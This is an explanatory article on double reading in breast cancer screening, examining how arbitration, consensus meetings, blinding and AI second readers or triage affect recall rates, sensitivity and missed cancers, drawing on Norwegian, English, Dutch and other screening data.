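# What double reading in breast screening shows about human review of cases flagged by AI

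## What is double reading, and where does an AI system fit into it?

In double reading, two people each examine the same mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and record a decision. If they disagree, a third person or a small group decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. Many organised breast cancer screening programmes in Europe use double reading. They invite women without symptoms at fixed intervals, such as every two years from age 50 to 69 in Norway and every three years from 50 to 70 in the United Kingdom.

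Some trials and services now give one of these reading roles to an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained on large collections of mammograms to pick out possible cancers. One reason is a shortage of radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028.

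The change also affects the reviewer who makes the final decision. This reviewer used to receive cases that had worried a colleague, and now receives some that only an AI system picked out. The most extreme version is flags-only review, in which the final reviewer sees only the cases that an AI system has flagged.

### One woman's mammogram

BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme, keeps unusually complete records of each step of double reading. Two radiologists independently look at a woman's images and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give each breast a 1, the screen is negative and the woman waits for her next invitation.

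A score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to a consensus meeting, even though a 2 means "probably benign". The case is discordant if the other radiologist gave it a 1. The two radiologists discuss the images and consult a third if they cannot agree. They then either recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the case as a negative screen. The tests, which may include more imaging and a biopsy, show whether she has cancer or the recall was a false alarm.

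For everyone else, the answer comes later, if at all. An interval cancer is diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A next-round cancer is found at the next scheduled screen. Neither proves that a reader made a mistake, because some of these tumours were too small to see at the earlier screen or had not yet formed. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which specialists who knew where the cancer had appeared could see it on the earlier images in about 20–25% of interval cancers.

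### The same path for 1,000 women

Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screen. In rounded figures per 1,000 women, both radiologists scored 897 mammograms as normal. The other 103 went to a consensus meeting, 74 with a raised score from one radiologist and 29 with a raised score from both. At the meeting, 62 cases were dismissed and 41 women were recalled, of whom 6 had cancer and 35 did not. Another 2 of the 1,000 women were diagnosed with breast cancer over the next two years.

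The standard measures of screening all come out of those few numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | In these 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back | 41 of 1,000, or 4.1% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 6 |
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of the cases in a given pile that are cancer | 8 of 1,000, or 0.8% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cancers that are recalled | 6 of 8, or 75% |
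| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who are not recalled | 957 of 992, or 96.5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 6 of 41, or 15% |

Two of these measures depend on what researchers count. PPV depends on which group of women they consider: 15% of the recalled women have cancer, but only about 6% of the women whose cases reached the meeting do. Sensitivity depends on how long researchers wait and which later cancers they include, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the follow-up is similar. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give a sensitivity of 83% for double reading, pooled from three studies that had looked for interval cancers over one, two and three years. Warren and colleagues followed women in two London screening centres for 39 months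 and also counted next-round cancers, which gave ordinary double reading a sensitivity of 48%. The London readers were not necessarily worse, because most of the extra cancers were ones that no reader had recalled at the time, and including them lowered the sensitivity.

### Threshold and ability

A reader forms some degree of suspicion about an image and then has to decide whether to recall the woman. The degree of suspicion can be drawn as a horizontal line, from none on the left to near certainty on the right, with two bell-shaped curves above it. The tall curve on the left shows women without cancer, and the much smaller one on the right shows women with cancer. The curves overlap because some harmless tissue looks suspicious and some cancers barely show. The decision threshold is a vertical line on this diagram, and the reader recalls every woman to the right of it.

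Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, their peaks are a distance *d* apart, and the threshold is a distance *c* to the right of the left-hand peak. Then specificity is Φ(*c*) and sensitivity is Φ(*d* − *c*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *x*. In an invented example with *d* = 2.5 and *c* = 1.8, a reader who examines 1,000 women, 8 of them with cancer, finds 6 cancers and raises 36 false alarms, close to the Norwegian result. If the threshold moves left to *c* = 1.4, the same reader finds 7 cancers but raises 80 false alarms. If it moves right to *c* = 2.2, the reader finds 5 cancers and raises 14 false alarms.

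The reader's ability to tell cancer from normal, measured by the distance between the peaks, was 2.5 in all three results. A better reader, with *d* = 3 and the threshold back at 1.8, would find 7 cancers with the original 36 false alarms. So a reader who finds fewer cancers may be worse at telling cancer from normal, or may be requiring more evidence before recalling anyone. The number of false alarms is needed to tell which. This distinction doesn't depend on suspicion following neat bell curves, which in reality it does not.

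### Which cases go to arbitration, and who decides

Arbitration is the final decision on a disputed or provisionally recalled case. Without it, a programme that acted on either reader's suspicion would recall all 103 women in the Norwegian example instead of 41. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), which is no longer in force, states that an arbitrator can raise the specificity of the reading but not its sensitivity. Sensitivity cannot rise because the arbitrator never sees a mammogram that both readers passed. In the Norwegian data, 735 of the 911 interval cancers, about four in five, arose in women whose images both radiologists had scored as normal, so those images never reached a consensus meeting.

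Programmes differ in which cases they send to arbitration. Under one common rule, they send only cases on which the readers disagree, and a woman whom both readers would recall goes straight to further tests. Under the other, used in Norway, they send every case that either reader would recall, even when both agree. English services choose which rule to follow, and Warren and colleagues studied one centre of each kind. With two human readers, arbitrators reviewed 3.9% of cases at the centre that sent only disagreements and 11.3% at the centre that sent every proposed recall.

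The rule also seems to affect how the first two readers read. Before arbitration, if a case is counted as recalled when either reader wanted to recall it, specificity was 93.6% at the discordant-only centre and 88.8% at the other. Readers at the second centre also flagged slightly more of the cancers that surfaced later, though the numbers were small. Both differences are consistent with a lower threshold for recall at the second centre, which makes sense because readers who know that colleagues will check every recall can flag more doubtful cases. Warren and colleagues attribute the gap in specificity to the difference in workflow. A comparison of two centres can't rule out other causes, but the gap nearly disappeared after arbitration, when specificities were 96.4% and 96.6%.

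In arbitration, either a single third reader makes the decision or two or more readers make it together in a consensus meeting. The rules for reaching consensus vary. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009) describes a programme in which the two radiologists discussed their discrepant readings and referred the woman if either of them still thought it necessary. In the London study, by contrast, the pairs of arbitrators had to agree on a joint opinion.

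### Where an AI system can enter

An AI system for mammography gives each case a score, and the operating point is the score above which it flags the case. This is like a human reader's decision threshold, except that somebody sets it deliberately. For the Google system in the London study, the developer used 10,000 earlier cases from each centre to choose that centre's operating point. The system drew boxes around suspicious areas that scored above that point but did not display the scores.

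What reaches the final reviewer depends on where in the pathway a programme puts such a system.

| Arrangement | What the final reviewer sees | What no person sees | Flags-only review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader | Cases that the human reader or the AI flagged, subject to the local arbitration rule | Nothing: one person reads every mammogram | No |
| AI reads after two people | AI flags on mammograms that both people passed | Nothing: two people read every mammogram | Yes, for the added step |
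| Triage: low scores go to one reader, high scores to two | Cases that a human reader flagged | Nothing: at least one person reads every mammogram | No |
| Triage: low scores go to no reader | Cases from the AI-flagged group only | Every mammogram below the operating point | Yes |
| AI marks shown to a reader | Cases flagged by people who had the marks in view | Nothing, if people still read every mammogram | No |

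When an AI system replaces the second reader, more cases go to arbitration and the mix of cases changes. In the London study, the share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the discordant-only centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. Many of the added cases were mammograms that the AI had flagged and the human reader had passed. The arbitrators saw the AI's boxes laid over the images and the human reader's opinion on paper, so they could tell which opinion was the AI's. They could also consult the woman's earlier mammograms where these existed, which the AI did not analyse. Arbitrators also see cases that only the human reader flagged, so this is not flags-only review. But for each case that only the AI flagged, they are in much the same position as a flags-only reviewer.

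When the AI reads after two people, the final reviewer for that step sees only mammograms that the AI has flagged and two colleagues have already cleared. This fits the definition of flags-only review exactly. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a cancer, the woman gets the result she would have had without the AI, so the programme loses only the benefit it hoped to gain from the extra reading.

Triage uses the AI score to decide how many people read each case. In the milder version, a low score removes one of the two human readings, and the remaining reader can still send a worrying case forward. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, Silvia Deandrea, president of the screening group Gisma, describes a similar new recommendation from Italian experts that two radiologists need not analyse every mammogram. In the stronger version, a low score removes both readings, so people review only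 the flagged cases. No reader can then catch a cancer that scores below the operating point, and reviewers can still dismiss one that scores above it. The trade news site AuntMinnieEurope quotes simulations for Germany in which the workload falls by up to 57% if no person reads the normal images, but that figure does not show how many cancers would be among the unread images. Warren and colleagues also mention the option of sending cases with very high AI confidence straight to recall, which would remove the final human review from those cases.

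The last arrangement leaves all the human roles in place and puts the AI's marks on the reader's screen. It is formally separate from flags-only review, but in practice a reader could come to inspect the marked spots and skim the rest, which would amount to flags-only review of regions within the image. A related worry is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when one's own examination of the case would have led to a better decision. In the European Commission's July 2026 version of the European guidelines, the expert group suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and suggests against replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. The group rated the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

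A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is now comparing some of these arrangements directly. Researchers plan to include 660,000 women at 30 screening centres, according to the University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)*. According to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, the trial compares the current pathway of two readers with AI as the second reader and with AI for triage, and the researchers randomise whole clinic days instead of individual women. The trial opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports for the Xinhua news agency that at least one radiologist will still read every image while the trial runs. EDITH can therefore show how AI changes the work of human readers and arbitrators, but it will not test a service in which no person looks at the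 images that the AI passes.

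## What do a second reader and an arbitrator add when all the readers are people?

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of English screening results for 805,206 women at 33 centres. The centres found 7,055 cancers, and for 627 (8.9%) only the second reader had wanted to recall the woman. That is about 8 additional cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

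The centres also recalled fewer women than the first reader would have recalled alone. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women, and the two readers between them flagged 6.19%. After disagreements went to arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of double reading a little. If the first reader flagged a cancer and the arbitrators dismissed it, that cancer is missing from the 7,055, although a programme with one reader would have recalled the woman. The results for the "first reader alone" are also partly hypothetical, because every first reader knew that a colleague would read the same images. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that the researchers warned that a single reader might not perform like the first member of a team. Second readers weren't always independent, since at 21 of the 33 centres they could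 look up the first reader's opinion.

### Are the additional cancers worth finding?

The cancers that only the second reader flagged were milder on average. More of them were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. The others were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. Pathologists grade tumours from 1 to 3 by how abnormal the cells look, and grade 3 tumours tend to grow fastest.

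| Cancers in the English cohort | Flagged by the first reader | Flagged by the second reader only |
|---|---|---|
| Share that were DCIS | 22.0% | 30.5% |
| Mean size of invasive cancers | 16.7 mm | 14.2 mm |
| Invasive cancers of grade 1 | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Invasive cancers of grade 3 | 20.9% | 14.9% |
| DCIS of high grade | 63.9% | 56.9% |

This table can be interpreted in two ways. The second reader may be catching cancers early, when they are small and have rarely reached the lymph nodes. Or some of these cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman and finding them leads to treatment she did not need. DCIS is central to the dispute because some of it never becomes invasive. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) notes that European guidelines had recommended limiting the proportion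 of DCIS among detected cancers, but that other research had linked the detection of DCIS to lower rates of interval cancer.

The table cannot answer this question, because a dangerous cancer caught early and a harmless one can look the same to a pathologist. Doctors treat both, so nobody learns what an individual tumour would have done if left untreated. A better test would compare deaths, or later advanced cancers, between women whose mammograms had one reader and similar women whose mammograms had two. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had no such follow-up and called for it.

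The figures do show that second readers find more than trivial disease. About 70% of their additional cancers were invasive, and more than half of the DCIS was high grade. A smaller audit from Swindon supports this. Kimura, Hobson and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), reviewed five years of cancers that only one of two readers had called. Of these 132 cancers, three quarters were invasive, and 28% of the invasive ones were grade 3.

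### Why recall fell in England and rose in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, adding a second reader raised the recall rate. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 screens in a southern Dutch region where neither radiologist saw the other's decision. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

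The Dutch region recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, and English centres sent disagreements to arbitration. The effect of that choice is a short sum:

recalls after double reading = first reader's recalls + second reader's additions − arbitrators' dismissals

For the English cohort, this gives 38,295 + 11,562 − 16,994 = 32,863. Arbitrators could dismiss more women than the second reader had added because they also reviewed women whom the first reader had flagged and the second had passed. In the Dutch series, the last term is zero, so the sum is 2,928 + 612 = 3,540. Without arbitration, a second reader can only raise recall or leave it unchanged.

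Cancers follow the same sum. If arbitrators dismiss a woman who has cancer, they give back part of what the second reader gained.

The Dutch rule keeps every cancer the second reader finds, but it produces more false alarms. The second reader's 612 recalls included 530 women without cancer, or 6.5 false alarms for each cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. Many of these false alarms were fairly mild. Radiologists had placed about three quarters of the second reader's additions in a low-suspicion category, for findings that need further imaging before anyone can judge them, and 69% of the women needed only imaging, not a biopsy.

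Double reading with arbitration can still recall more women than a single reader would. Posso and colleagues studied 28,636 screens in Barcelona, where radiologists settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. Double reading recalled 1,366 women and found 148 cancers, while the first radiologist alone would have recalled 1,322 women and found 137. The arbitrators there dismissed slightly fewer women than the second reader added.

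| Programme | What happened to disagreements | Recall, first reader alone | Recall, double reading | Cancers added by the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Arbitration | 4.76% | 4.08% | 627 of 7,055 (8.9%) |
| Southern Netherlands | Recall of every woman flagged by either reader | 3.0% | 3.6% | 82 of 698 (11.7%) |
| Barcelona | Consensus or arbitration | 4.6% | 4.8% | 11 of 148 (7.4%) |

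Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective, partly because the difference in detection was not statistically significant. With only 11 cancers at issue, the study was too small to distinguish a real gain of that size from chance, and the larger English and Dutch series do show a gain. Posso and colleagues put the cost of each additional cancer at €16,684, about twice the average cost of a cancer found by single reading. Their model also assumes that, under single reading, all 11 would have surfaced as interval cancers within two years, which people who worry about overdiagnosis doubt. Coolen and colleagues saw little to save in the Netherlands, where radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 cost of a screen.

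### How much one reader's suspicion is worth

Martiniussen and colleagues recorded the scores each mammogram received from two Norwegian radiologists before the consensus meeting, so their data can show how much agreement between the two matters. The table divides the 487,118 women by how many radiologists gave a raised score. The last two columns show how many women were not recalled but later developed cancer.

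| Radiologists with a raised score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Not recalled | Interval cancers | Next-round cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 3,234 | 20 | 34 |
| One | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 27,008 | 97 | 243 |
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 437,096 | 735 | 1,650 |

When both radiologists were suspicious, 16.4% of the women had a cancer detected at that screen, compared with 1.9% when only one was. A single raised score is therefore weak evidence, but a programme can't ignore it, because 697 of the 3,024 screen-detected cancers (23%) came from cases where the radiologists disagreed. In *Screening-detected breast cancers*, Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009) found almost the same share, 23.6%, in an earlier set of about a million Norwegian screens.

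The Norwegian percentage is higher than the English 8.9% partly because it counts cancers that either radiologist had passed, while the English one counts only those the first reader had passed. Norwegian readers also send cases forward at a low level of suspicion.

The consensus meeting had to find those 697 cancers among nearly 36,000 cases. It recalled a quarter of the cases, and 7.9% of the women it recalled had cancer. That is four times the rate among all the cases, so the radiologists clearly chose better than chance. The meeting recalled 77% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged, and 21% of the women recalled from this group had cancer.

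### How a dismissal can be right and still leave a risk

The meetings dismissed 30,242 cases, and 117 of those women (3.9 per 1,000) developed an interval cancer, meaning one that appeared before the next screen was due. Among women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as normal, the rate was 1.7 per 1,000.

After adjusting for age and for whether the woman had been screened before, Martiniussen and colleagues found that the odds ratio for interval cancer was 2.4 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.9) for dismissed women compared with women who had two normal readings. Because interval cancer is so rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks, so a dismissed woman was more than twice as likely to develop one. For next-round cancer the odds ratio was 2.8.

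Both facts hold at once because of where the dismissed women came from. Of the 50,022 women whose cases reached a meeting, 3,024 had cancer found at once and another 394 had an interval or next-round cancer after dismissal. Together they make up 6.8% of the pile. The meetings sent most of them for tests, which left 394 among the 30,242 dismissed women, or 1.3%. This is a large reduction, but it started from a high level. Among women with two normal readings the same count gives 0.5%. (Not all the women had returned for another screen, so both of these percentages are slightly too low.)

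Not all 394 cancers should be counted as mistakes. If the dismissed women had developed interval cancer at the same rate as women with two normal readings, they would have had about 51 cases instead of 117, so only the other 66 or so need a special explanation. Some of the cancers may also have been unrelated to the spot that had worried a radiologist, growing elsewhere in the same breast or in the other one.

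A second comparison helps separate a woman's own risk from the effect of the decision. Some women had hospital tests that found no cancer. They received the tests that dismissed women missed, yet their odds of a later interval cancer were still 1.8 times those of women with two normal readings. Part of the added risk therefore seems to belong to women whose mammograms look suspicious, whatever the meeting decides. But for next-round cancer, the odds ratio was 1.7 for women cleared by tests and 2.8 for dismissed women, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Some of the dismissed women probably did have a cancer that further tests would have found.

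The interval cancers after a dismissal had a median diameter of 20 mm. About half were grade 3, the highest grade, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers after two normal readings were similar. These figures bear only loosely on the dispute about overdiagnosis, because a cancer that causes symptoms within two years is likely to be fast-growing. The slow-growing cancers among the dismissed cases would be found at the next screen or later.

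Recalling everybody would not be attractive. Norway would have had to recall all 30,242 women to find at most 394 cancers, or one for every 77 women. Among the discordant cases that its meetings did recall, there was one cancer for every 13. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering women whose cases were dismissed another screen after one year, but acknowledge that this would also lead to more false alarms and more work.

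The same pattern appears elsewhere. In the earlier Norwegian data, 117 interval cancers (by coincidence the same number) followed 40,312 dismissals, a rate of 2.9 per 1,000. Martiniussen and colleagues also cite a British study that found 6.1 to 7.7 interval cancers per 1,000 dismissed women, compared with 2.9 per 1,000 after a negative screen. Both British rates are probably higher because women there wait three years between screens, but the rate after dismissal is again two to three times the rate after a negative screen.

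### Counting the cancers that arbitration loses

Researchers can usually count the cancers an arbitrator dismisses only after they surface. But radiologists in the southern Netherlands recalled every woman whose two readers disagreed, so doctors had already tested the women an arbitrator would have dismissed. Researchers could then ask a third radiologist to arbitrate the old images and count the cancers that would have been missed.

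Arbitration did poorly in a set of 43,184 screens, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's opinions. If the third radiologist had settled every disagreement, the recall rate would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.2%, or about 500 fewer recalls. But the programme's sensitivity would have dropped from 83.2% to 76.0%, a loss of nearly 30 cancers. The share of recalled women with cancer would have risen from 22% to 31%, which looks like an improvement only if the lost cancers are not counted.

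Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, tested a narrower rule on the same mammograms. A third radiologist arbitrated disagreements only when the reader who favoured recall had chosen BI-RADS 0, the low-suspicion category. About 7% of recalls in that category turned out to be cancer. The rule would have reduced recall from 3.4% to 2.8% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%. The researchers recommend it and say it does not decrease detection, but it would have missed about eight more cancers while avoiding about 260 recalls. That decrease in detection was too small to be statistically significant. For each additional cancer missed, this rule would avoid roughly twice as many recalls as the broader one.

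These decisions were retrospective, and a radiologist might be more careful or more cautious when a woman is waiting for the answer. An earlier Dutch study, *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004), followed a panel in actual practice. The two readers disagreed about 332 of the 65,779 women studied, and discussion between them resolved all but 183 of those cases. A panel then reviewed the remaining cases, and any one of its three radiologists could refer the woman.

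The panel referred 89 women, and 20 of them had cancer. Of the 94 women it dismissed, 3 had a cancer at the disputed spot when they came back two years later, so the panel caught 20 of 23 cancers. Arbitration could do little to reduce referrals because the programme already recalled so few women. Referring all 183 women would have raised the referral rate only from 0.8% to 0.9% at repeat screens and from 1.5% to 1.7% at first screens.

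An arbitrator who cannot tell the disputed cancers from the disputed false alarms does worse. In the Dutch series of 99,013 screens, 998 women came back for tests after only one of the two radiologists had flagged them, and 100 of these women had cancer. The technologists who took the images had also noted whether they would recall each woman. They would have recalled 337 of the 998, of whom 40 had cancer, and passed the other 661, of whom 60 had cancer. The cancer rates in the two groups, 12% and 9%, are so close that the difference could be chance. If the technologists' opinion had settled the disagreements, recall would have fallen from 3.6% to 2.9%, but the programme would have missed 60 of the 100 disputed cancers.

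Results from Ireland are more encouraging but less complete. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes research by Nuala Healy and colleagues on 187,333 screens at a Dublin centre. Groups of three to five radiologists met to review the 1.3% of screens on which the readers disagreed, and recalled the women in 40% of these cases. Those recalls found 9.4% of all the cancers the centre diagnosed. Healy and colleagues concluded that consensus review cut recall without affecting detection. However, the centre had poor records of interval cancers, which are needed to tell whether any of the women in the other 60% had cancer.

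British audits have the same gap, since most describe the cancers that arbitration found but not those it missed. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 5,635 arbitrations over two screening rounds in the Coventry area. A third reader recalled the woman in 27% of these cases, which led to the detection of 128 cancers, 3.6% of the service's total. Garnett left the cancers that followed dismissals to a future audit. At King's College Hospital in London, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations*, found that the readers had disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers (8.5%). The second reader had spotted 69% of the 57. Most of the abnormalities were small, with 85% measuring 15 mm or less.

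### When arbitrators also review agreed recalls

ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, looked for published research on arbitrating cases that both readers would recall and found none. The Norwegian figures give some idea of the risk of dismissing such cases. The meetings dismissed 3,234 women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as suspicious, and 20 of them (6.2 per 1,000) developed an interval cancer. The rate was 3.6 per 1,000 among dismissed women whose mammograms only one radiologist had scored as suspicious. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, because suspicion from two readers is stronger evidence of cancer than suspicion from one.

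Two British services reported results after they began sending recalls to arbitration even when both readers agreed, both in the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*. In Gateshead, Morrell, Lowes and colleagues compared the year to June 2019 with the year to June 2022. Recall fell from 7.1% to 4.6% at first screens and from 3.0% to 2.1% at repeat screens, and cancer detection did not fall. The national target for recall had come down at the same time, so the readers may have raised their thresholds. Morrell and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of arbitration.

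The Plymouth service introduced a consensus meeting for all recalls from first screens except those that both readers had given the highest suspicion score. Omidiji, Toth and colleagues report that recall at first screens fell from 12.4% in 2016/17 to 8.4% in 2021/22, while the cancer detection rate rose from 6.2 to 13.8 per 1,000. The meeting cannot have raised detection directly, because arbitrators only remove women from the recall list. The rise must reflect changes in the women or the readers, or chance in a small sample. The later year had only 2,315 first screens, which implies about 32 detected cancers. The steady or rising detection in these audits is therefore weak evidence that the arbitrators dismissed no cancers, and neither audit reports interval cancers.

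An American practice tried something closer to reviewing only flagged cases, with a radiologist doing the flagging instead of an AI. In the United States a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Health Imaging's *Breast team cuts recall rates 2 easy ways while maintaining cancer-detection performance* describes a seven-month trial in which a second radiologist looked only at the cases the first wanted to recall. If the two disagreed, a third decided, and the team had to finish within 24 hours of the first reading. The practice had started from a recall rate of 11.1%, far above the European figures, and found 3.8 cancers per 1,000 women. According to the headline, recall fell and detection was maintained. A second radiologist who sees only recalls can spare women unnecessary tests but, unlike the second readers in England and the Netherlands, cannot find cancers the first reader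 missed.

### One arbitrator or a group

Services have differed on whether one person or a group should arbitrate, without much evidence to guide them. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a study of 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014, reports that 13 used a single third reader and 33 used a group of two or more. In 2016 the English programme began to let qualified radiographers arbitrate alone or lead a panel. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) gives flexibility and fewer delays when staff are short as reasons for the change, but does not include accuracy among them.

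None of the studies above had a single arbitrator and a group review the same disputed cases. Comparing results between services cannot replace that test, as the results of these studies show when set side by side.

| Service | Who decided | Discordant cases sent to them, share of all screens | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Two radiologists, and a third if needed | 7.4% | 25% | 8% |
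| Coventry area | One third reader | Not reported | 27% | 8% |
| Dublin | Three to five radiologists | 1.3% | 40% | Not reported |
| Netherlands (2004) | Three radiologists, any of whom could refer | 0.3% | 49% | 22% |

The larger groups recalled a larger share of their cases, but they also received fewer cases, which had been more heavily selected. Dutch readers had already discussed their disagreements before the panel met, and Norwegian readers forwarded anything that was not clearly normal. The figures in the last two columns depend heavily on which cases the earlier readers forwarded, so they are weak evidence of whether three people judge better than one.

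The rule a group uses to decide may also matter more than its size. In an invented example, three radiologists judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of recalling a certain cancer and a 30% chance of recalling a certain harmless finding. If any one of them can recall the woman, the group recalls the cancer 97% of the time and the harmless finding 66% of the time. If a majority decides, the figures are 78% and 22%. If all three must agree, they are 34% and 3%. A single arbitrator, at 70% and 30%, misses more cancers and raises more false alarms than the majority.

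Members of real groups discuss the images, so their opinions are not independent and a majority vote is likely to help less. One confident member may also sway the others. In its *Arbitration guidance*, Public Health England asks services to review each arbitrator's results every year and to include interval cancers in the audit. A service can learn from these reviews which cancers its arbitrators dismissed, but not whether a different arbitrator or a group would have recalled those women.

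## Does it matter whether a reviewer knows the earlier opinion?

A second opinion is most useful when the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two readers each find 80 of the same 100 cancers, and a programme recalls every woman either reader flags. The number of cancers the pair finds then depends on how many they both miss.

| Overlap between the two readers' misses | Cancers both readers miss | Cancers at least one reader finds |
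|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 80 |
| Half | 10 | 90 |
| Only as much as chance produces (independent errors) | 4 | 96 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

Errors are independent when one reader is just as likely to miss a cancer whether or not the other reader missed it. Each reader then misses 20% of the 20 cancers that the other missed, so both miss the same 4 cancers.

Real readers share more misses than that even if they never communicate, because some cancers are harder to see than others. Say each reader has a 10% chance of missing any of 80 easy cancers and a 60% chance of missing any of 20 hard ones. Each still misses 20 on average, but together they miss 0.8 of the easy cancers and 7.2 of the hard ones, or 8 instead of 4. In general,

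share missed by both = *m*² + *v*

where *m* is the average chance of missing a cancer and *v* is the variance of that chance from one cancer to the next. In this example both terms are 0.04.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, took this reasoning from engineering research on backup systems and applied it to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Their earlier work had suggested that the software tended to fail on the same cancers as the readers. More recent AI systems also share some of the readers' weaknesses. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on Australian cancers. The models found 83% and 80% of the cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screen, compared with 90% and 87% of those that the screening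 programme had detected without such a miss. An AI reader can therefore still find cancers that radiologists miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this a partly shared blind spot and identifies no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers to measure it.

Independence also helps reduce false alarms, because a second reader who doesn't share the first reader's mistake can contradict it. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues combined several radiologists' independent assessments of the same mammograms. Majority voting and two similar rules detected more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

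A reader who sees a colleague's opinion may copy it, which adds to the shared errors that difficult images already cause. Hiding the earlier opinion, called blinding, can prevent the copying but not the shared errors caused by difficult images.

### Seeing a colleague's decision

The largest study of blinding, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compares results for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. It uses data from CO-OPS, an English trial that randomised the order in which second readers saw their cases. The trial did not randomise blinding, which depended on each centre's usual practice. Second readers were blind to the first opinion for 34% of the women. For these cases, the software displayed the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. Second readers could still have looked it up in the paper notes, but the researchers thought this was rare because the service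 was so busy.

When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% of the time if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed her, the second reader recalled her 2.32% of the time if the decision was visible and 2.33% if it was hidden. So second readers seem to have copied some recalls but not passes. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, about 5 of every 100 women whom the first reader recalled would have missed arbitration because the second reader copied the recall.

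A Dutch study had a stronger design. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covered 87,487 screens in a region that switched between blinded and non-blinded reading every month. The region recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. The table compares the English results with the Dutch ones, which come from Cancer.fr's 2014 summary.

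| | England, blinded | England, not blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| PPV of recall | 22.1% | 20.6% | 22% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83% | 76% |

Blinding was associated with fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands. The difference in arbitration can explain this, because blinded readers disagree more often and only the English centres had arbitrators to dismiss some of the extra disagreements. When the Dutch disagreements were arbitrated retrospectively, the results moved towards the English pattern, with a recall rate of 2.2% and a PPV of 31.2% after blinded reading, compared with 2.3% and 27.5% after non-blinded reading.

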